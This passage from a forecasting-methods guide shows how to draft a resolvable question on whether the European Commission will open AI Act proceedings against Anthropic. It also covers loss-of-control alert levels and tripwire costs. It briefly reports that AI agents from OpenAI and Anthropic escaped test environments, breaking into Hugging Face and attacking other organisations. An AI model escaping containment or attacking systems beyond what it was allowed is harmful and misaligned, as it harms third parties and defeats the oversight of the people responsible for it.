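- carry on as before: $5 million × p
- require approval: $20,000 + $1 million × p
- switch off: $200,000

Approval becomes worthwhile when p passes 0.5%, but switching off becomes the best choice only when p passes 18%. The firm could use these thresholds as tripwires if its managers had agreed what probability each level implied for them. They might decide that Level 3 means a monthly chance of about 1% for a firm like theirs and Level 4 about 20%. Without such estimates, "High" and "Severe" leave as much room for misunderstanding as "low probability" did in Israel in 1973.

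Different users also need different responses. At Level 3, a regulator might demand incident records from developers, while a hospital might stop its agents from changing prescriptions. Each organization should name the person who can order its response, because a level announced on a Friday evening is of little use if nobody has the authority to act until Monday.

The strongest measures probably belong earlier on the scale than their names suggest. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. A plan that waits for Level 5 relies on controls that have already failed. The firm should test its off switch while the level is low, and it can accept many false alarms when the response is easy to carry out and reverse, such as requiring approval.

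### Changing a forecast or changing a plan

A high information score doesn't guarantee that an indicator is worth watching. The contractor in the earlier example would lose $10 million if the government left, and could avoid the whole loss by preparing early. The ministry's order scores 19% no matter how much preparation costs, but its value in money depends on that cost.

| Cost of preparing | Best plan without the indicator | Value of watching for the order |
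| --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | Prepare now | $25,000 |
| $2 million | Wait | $300,000 |
| $5 million | Wait | Nothing |

In the middle row, waiting has an expected cost of $1 million. Watching for the order reduces that to $700,000: an average of $300,000 from spending $2 million in the 15% of cases where the order appears, plus an expected loss of $400,000 from departures without an order. In the last row, the order would change the managers' forecast but not their plan, because even a 40% chance of losing $10 million doesn't justify spending $5 million.

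Information scores also don't account for lead time. The superforecasters' most informative question requires a million deaths and a failed response, by which time it would be far too late to start preparing. The Institute for Security and Technology's scale gives earlier warning because it begins with laboratory findings and isolated incidents. It is also easier to explain to a minister than a percentage of maximum information, and producing it took far less work than conducting 24 interviews and several rounds of forecasts.

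But the scale gives no reason to think that a move from Level 2 to Level 3 makes loss of control much more likely. More incidents might only mean that more people are using AI, or that companies are reporting more honestly. To build a conditional tree, someone has to estimate how likely the indicator is and how much it would change the forecast. These estimates may be poor. McCaslin and colleagues found that their forecasters often began with contradictory answers, and there is little evidence that people can forecast conditional events decades away. Estimates for a shift that may happen within a year are easier to check, so the method is probably better suited to forecasting changes in AI governance than to forecasting extinction.

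The trees are the better starting point for choosing indicators, and the levels are more useful after that. The contractor's managers could do a small version of the tree exercise in an afternoon. Each would name two or three events with at least a 10% chance of happening in time to act, and estimate the chance of losing the government's business with and without each event. They would drop the events with scores near zero. For each remaining event, they would write down what they would do the morning after it occurred, what that would cost, and who would give the order. If they would do nothing yet, they could drop that event too, unless it would help them interpret another one.

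## Drafting an indicator step by step: an EU investigation of an AI company

One event suitable for an indicator, a formal EU investigation of an AI company, was still undecided in early December 2026. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. AI agents from both companies had broken out of test environments over the summer. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations.

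By December 6 the Commission had not announced either investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected a decision in December or January. Nobody knows the outcome yet, so a question written now can't be worded to fit it.

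### What the Commission can do to an AI developer

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Article of the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | The Commission demands documents and answers from a developer | 91 |
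| Evaluation | Its staff or outside experts test the model | 92 |
| Required measures | It tells the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | 93 |
| Fine | It fines the developer up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 |

Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, as saying that information requests "will become mandatory" when these powers begin. A developer now risks a fine just for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that the powers start a year later for models already on the market before August 2025.

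When it evaluates a model, the Commission can ask for the source code and weights, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. It also has a panel of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

A fine takes longer because, under Article 101, the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fine for OpenAI would be about $1 billion, based on the roughly $35 billion in revenue it expected for 2026.

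### The legal act behind the word "investigation"

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 5(1) lets the Commission "initiate proceedings" that may end in a fine. Opening these proceedings is almost certainly what reporters mean by a formal investigation.

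The regulation doesn't define "investigation". According to its preamble, the Commission may "undertake investigations" before it opens proceedings, so a company can be under investigation in the ordinary sense for months before proceedings formally open. One of the regulation's articles lists information requests, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings as four separate actions. An author can therefore write an indicator that counts only the opening of proceedings and excludes the other three.

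But a question writer can't learn from the regulation what form the opening of a case takes, although closing one requires a decision. The regulation also doesn't require the Commission to announce that it has opened a case.

Press coverage in October had already shown why the distinction matters. On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies, and Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* described the step the same way. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU "is investigating" them. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* announced the opening of an investigation in its headline, but the article itself was about a request for information. The German site Golem went further and reported "official proceedings"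 in an article linked from aimo_admin's *#naendlich #eu #openai #antrophic* (2026).

A question based on headlines could have resolved Yes in October. Naming the legal act in the question avoids this, as it does with the Pentagon's two orders against Anthropic.

### Whether the law covers a test that went wrong

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also told Euronews that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

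A Commission official said that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory, and that the Hugging Face break-in affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but not its legal authority to do so. The wording of the Act supports that authority somewhat better. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though Scannell could answer that nobody at OpenAI meant to test an agent on Hugging Face. Article 55 helps the Commission more, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources seem to have this duty in mind when they suggest that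 the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Scannell may still be right, but his argument bears more on whether a fine would survive in court than on whether the Commission will open a case, since the Commission can open one without first proving that the Act applies. A question about whether it will open a case therefore depends much less on the legal dispute than a question about a fine would.

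### The decision, the shift and the routes to it

An indicator should start from a decision that someone has to make. Suppose an insurer in Utrecht uses Claude to read claims. Testing a second supplier's model and keeping it ready would cost €60,000. If Claude became unavailable, the insurer would lose €1 million more without this backup than with it. Its managers want to know when to spend the €60,000.

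The shift they fear is that, by the end of 2028, action by the Commission makes the Claude model they use unavailable in the EU. It could come about in several ways:

- The Commission opens proceedings, and Anthropic withdraws the model to avoid or reduce a fine.
- It evaluates the model and then tells Anthropic to restrict or withdraw it.
- It orders interim measures because of an urgent risk.
- Anthropic offers commitments that include taking the model off the European market.

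Only the first route requires the Commission to open proceedings. The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its other powers before then, and interim measures can keep a model off the market at that stage if there is an apparent breach of the Act. An indicator based on the opening of proceedings could therefore miss the fastest route to a withdrawal.

The opening is still the best single event to watch. It has a date, it probably comes early, and the Commission has reason to announce it. The managers can cover the gap by also agreeing to respond to interim measures, without adding them to the question.

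### Three drafts

Most people would begin with something close to the news story:

> **Draft 1.** Will the EU formally investigate Anthropic or OpenAI by the end of January?

The October requests might already count, depending on what "formally" means. "The EU" could include a national regulator applying EU law. The draft also resolves Yes if the Commission pursues only OpenAI, which would be much less informative for an insurer that uses Claude.

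> **Draft 2.** Will the European Commission open proceedings against Anthropic under Article 5(1) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 before April 1, 2027? The source is the Commission's website.

This version corrects the actor, the act and the company. It also sets a later deadline, because January was only an estimate from Bloomberg's sources and would leave no room for an ordinary delay. An author who cares about the month could add a deadline ladder with January and June.

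Draft 2 would work if the Commission published a decision that cited the article. But the press office might write only that the Commission had "opened a formal investigation under the AI Act", or publish the news after the deadline. The draft also has no start date, no fallback source and no rule for what to conclude if the Commission publishes nothing.

> **Draft 3. Will the European Commission open AI Act proceedings against Anthropic before April 1, 2027?** The question resolves Yes if, on or after December 7, 2026 and before April 1, 2027 (Brussels time), the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine on Anthropic under Article 101 of the AI Act. Article 5(1) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 describes these proceedings. They may concern any subject and may include other companies. The answer depends on the date of the opening, even if the Commission announces it later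 or closes the case soon afterwards. Requests for information or access, evaluations, structured dialogues, interim measures and statements of intent do not count, nor do cases under other laws or by other authorities. The sources, in order of priority, are a published Commission decision or press release, a statement by a named Commission official, and a written statement by Anthropic. A lower source counts only if no higher one settles the answer. If the Commission announces a "formal investigation" under the AI Act without citing an article, that counts unless the announcement identifies the step as one excluded above. If these sources do not show an opening by April 30, 2027, the question resolves No. If another EU body takes over the Commission's role, its proceedings count. If a new law or a court ruling removes the power to fine Anthropic before any proceedings open, the question is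 void. Any outcome that the criteria do not clearly cover is decided by the question's purpose, which is to show whether the Commission has moved from asking Anthropic questions to a case that could end in a fine.

The list of sources deliberately excludes newspapers. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried the December story with a Reuters credit, and Stanciuc's article followed two days later. Both rely on the same Bloomberg report, so a rule that accepted "three news organisations" would have counted one set of unnamed sources three times. With only the Commission and Anthropic as sources, the answer would be No if both kept the opening of an investigation secret. That risk seems small, since the Commission has announced its cases against large online platforms under a similar law.

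Anthropic's statement comes last because the company didn't make the decision, but it will know whether the Commission has notified it. Either side has a month, until April 30, to confirm an investigation that opens late.

The words "any subject" are debatable. With them, a case about late answers to the October request would resolve the question Yes, though the insurer would learn little from it about whether Anthropic's models are safe to sell. Restricting the question to the summer break-ins would exclude such a case. But the Commission might combine several complaints in one case, or describe the subject so generally that readers would disagree about whether it covered the break-ins. The broader wording will probably cause fewer disputes, and the insurer can accept some false alarms because the response costs only €60,000.

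The void clause is narrow. If the Commission loses interest or accepts Anthropic's explanation, the answer is No. The question is void if a court takes away the Commission's power to fine, because a No would then wrongly suggest that the Commission had decided in Anthropic's favour.

### Five invented outcomes

An author can find gaps in a draft by inventing awkward outcomes and asking someone else to apply the criteria. The events in this table are all fictional.

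| Invented outcome | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On January 12 a newspaper prints a leaked letter telling Anthropic that the Commission will open proceedings in February, but it never does | Arguable | No | No |
| On January 18 Italy's data protection authority opens an investigation of Anthropic over the summer break-ins | Arguable | No | No |
| On January 20 the Commission opens a competition case over Anthropic's cloud contracts | Yes | No | No |
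| On January 25 the Commission orders Anthropic to keep a new model off the market, without opening proceedings | Arguable | No | No |
| The Commission opens proceedings on March 30 and announces a "formal investigation under the AI Act" on April 6, citing no article | No | Arguable | Yes |

The leaked letter would be strong evidence that proceedings were coming, so forecasters should raise their estimates when they read it. It shouldn't decide the answer, though, because the Commission can change its mind. The competition case would wrongly resolve Draft 1 as Yes, since it would have nothing to do with the safety of Anthropic's models.

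The January 25 order is the most instructive. Under Draft 3, the indicator correctly reads No, because the question is about proceedings, but an insurer that therefore did nothing would be making a serious mistake. The managers need to write the separate response to interim measures next to the question, where whoever checks the indicator will see it.

Real events can also be used to test a draft. On October 14 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sent civil investigative demands to both companies, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. If a draft had referred only to "the Commission" investigating Anthropic, readers could have argued over which commission it meant.

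### How long the Commission took under another law

The AI Act's enforcement powers are too new to have a record. The nearest comparison is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces against very large online platforms. Under both laws, the Commission can request information and later open formal proceedings that may lead to a fine. Each row in the table below covers the time from the first public request to a company to the first proceedings against it, using dates from the Commission's announcements.

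| Company | First request | Proceedings opened | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | October 12, 2023 | December 18, 2023 | 67 |
| TikTok | October 19, 2023 | February 19, 2024 | 123 |
| Temu | June 28, 2024 | October 31, 2024 | 125 |
| AliExpress | November 6, 2023 | March 14, 2024 | 129 |
| Meta | October 19, 2023 | April 30, 2024 | 194 |
| Pornhub | June 13, 2024 | May 27, 2025 | 348 |
| Amazon, LinkedIn, Shein, Snapchat, YouTube | November 2023 to June 2024 | Not within a year | More than 365 |

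The median of the six completed waits is 127 days. Using only those six would be a mistake because it leaves out the companies against which the Commission opened no proceedings for at least a year. One of them, Shein, received its first request on the same day as Temu.

If the clock for Anthropic started on October 9, Draft 3's deadline falls on day 173. The Commission had opened proceedings against four of the 11 companies by day 173, a base rate of 36%. The same count gives 9% for a deadline at the end of January and 45% for one at the end of June.

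The starting date is uncertain. On September 9, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported an earlier batch of requests whose recipients the Commission didn't name. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that Virkkunen later described the first recipients only as providers of the most advanced models. If Anthropic was among them, at least 203 days will have passed by the deadline, which would add Meta to the count and raise the base rate to 45%.

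The list of companies probably makes proceedings look more common than they are. The Commission also sent routine requests to many platforms, and the requests that didn't lead to proceedings attract less attention. But the table leaves out second cases against the same company, which can move much faster. When TikTok launched an app that rewarded people for watching videos, the Commission demanded a risk assessment on April 17, 2024, and opened proceedings five days later.

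Bloomberg's report should raise the estimate considerably. Suppose such a report would appear in half of the cases where the Commission was about to open proceedings by the deadline, and in a tenth of the others. These figures are guesses, and they give a likelihood ratio of 5:

(0.5 × 0.36) / (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.64) = 0.18 / 0.244 = 74%

There are two reasons to lower the estimate. Bosse and colleagues found that large institutions, including the EU, rarely carry out announced plans within three months. The argument over the research exemption also gives the Commission's lawyers a reason to move slowly or settle for commitments. A probability of about 60% seems reasonable that the Commission opens an investigation by the end of March.

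### What response the indicator can justify

A high probability limits how much an indicator can change a forecast. If the Commission has a 60% chance of opening proceedings, the insurer already expects them, so the announcement will contain little news. In symbols, with S for the shift and I for the indicator:

P(S|I) = P(I|S) × P(S) / P(I)

P(I|S) can't exceed 1, so the indicator can multiply the chance of the shift by at most 1/0.6, or 1.67. If the managers put the chance of losing Claude at 5%, the opening of proceedings can raise it to at most 8.3%, however the indicator is worded. Before Bloomberg's report, when the base rate was 36%, an opening could have multiplied the chance by up to 2.8.

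Suppose the managers think that proceedings would open by March 31 in 80% of the cases where they lose Claude. An opening would then raise the chance of losing Claude from 5% to 6.7%, and no opening by the deadline would lower it to 2.5%. Preparation would prevent a €1 million loss if they lost Claude, so it is worth €50,000 today, €67,000 after an opening and €25,000 if March passes without one. If preparation costs €60,000, it makes sense to wait and pay for it only if proceedings open.

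That is a narrow margin. If the second model cost €80,000, an opening wouldn't justify it, and the managers would need a stronger indicator such as preliminary findings against Anthropic. If it cost €40,000, they should buy it now. The agreed response might read:

> If Draft 3 resolves Yes, the head of technology orders a test of a second model within ten working days, at a cost of up to €60,000. If the Commission orders interim measures against any Claude model, the head of technology starts moving claims to another supplier the same day, whatever the answer to Draft 3. If neither has happened by April 1, 2027, the managers spend nothing and review the risk in June.

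The Digital Services Act cases also give a rough idea of the lead time. The Commission fined X on December 5, 2025, which was 718 days after it opened proceedings. TikTok was not fined, but it agreed 105 days after its proceedings opened to withdraw its rewards scheme from the EU permanently. An insurer that needs three months to switch models would have had enough time in both cases, but with only about two weeks to spare in TikTok's.

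### Changing the wording later

Some revision is unavoidable, because the Commission may amend its procedure or use an unexpected term. But the author risks changing the question to match what has happened. Suppose the Commission sends Anthropic a second, angrier request in February, and newspapers call it an escalation. The author may feel that the question was really about this, and add "or a further request for information". Under Draft 3 the answer for that event was clearly No, so the new words would turn a correct No into a Yes.

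Before publishing a revision, the author tests the old and new wording on all five invented outcomes and on whatever prompted the change. If a clear answer switches between Yes and No, the revision is a new question and needs its own start date and forecasts. The old question stays open under its old wording. If every clear answer stays the same and only an arguable one becomes clear, the revision is a clarification.

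For example, if the EU renumbers Article 5(1), correcting the reference changes no outcome. But if the Commission creates a step called "preliminary proceedings", which Draft 3 doesn't mention, the author could use the statement of purpose to rule that the step counts only if it can lead directly to a fine. The author should ideally publish that ruling before the Commission uses the step against Anthropic. Afterwards, people will already know which answer each reading produces, so someone who has neither forecast the question nor has to pay for the response should decide.

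Deadlines need a stricter rule. If the Commission opens proceedings on April 2, 2027, Draft 3 resolves No, even though the deadline passed only two days earlier. The author can ask a new question with a June deadline at any time, but extending the old one would hide that the warning came late.

The author should keep every earlier version of the question, with the date and a sentence on the reason for the change. Forecasts made before a clarification should stay attached to the text that the forecasters read. The managers can change their planned response without changing the question. For example, if the price of a second model falls to €40,000 in January, they can buy it that day.
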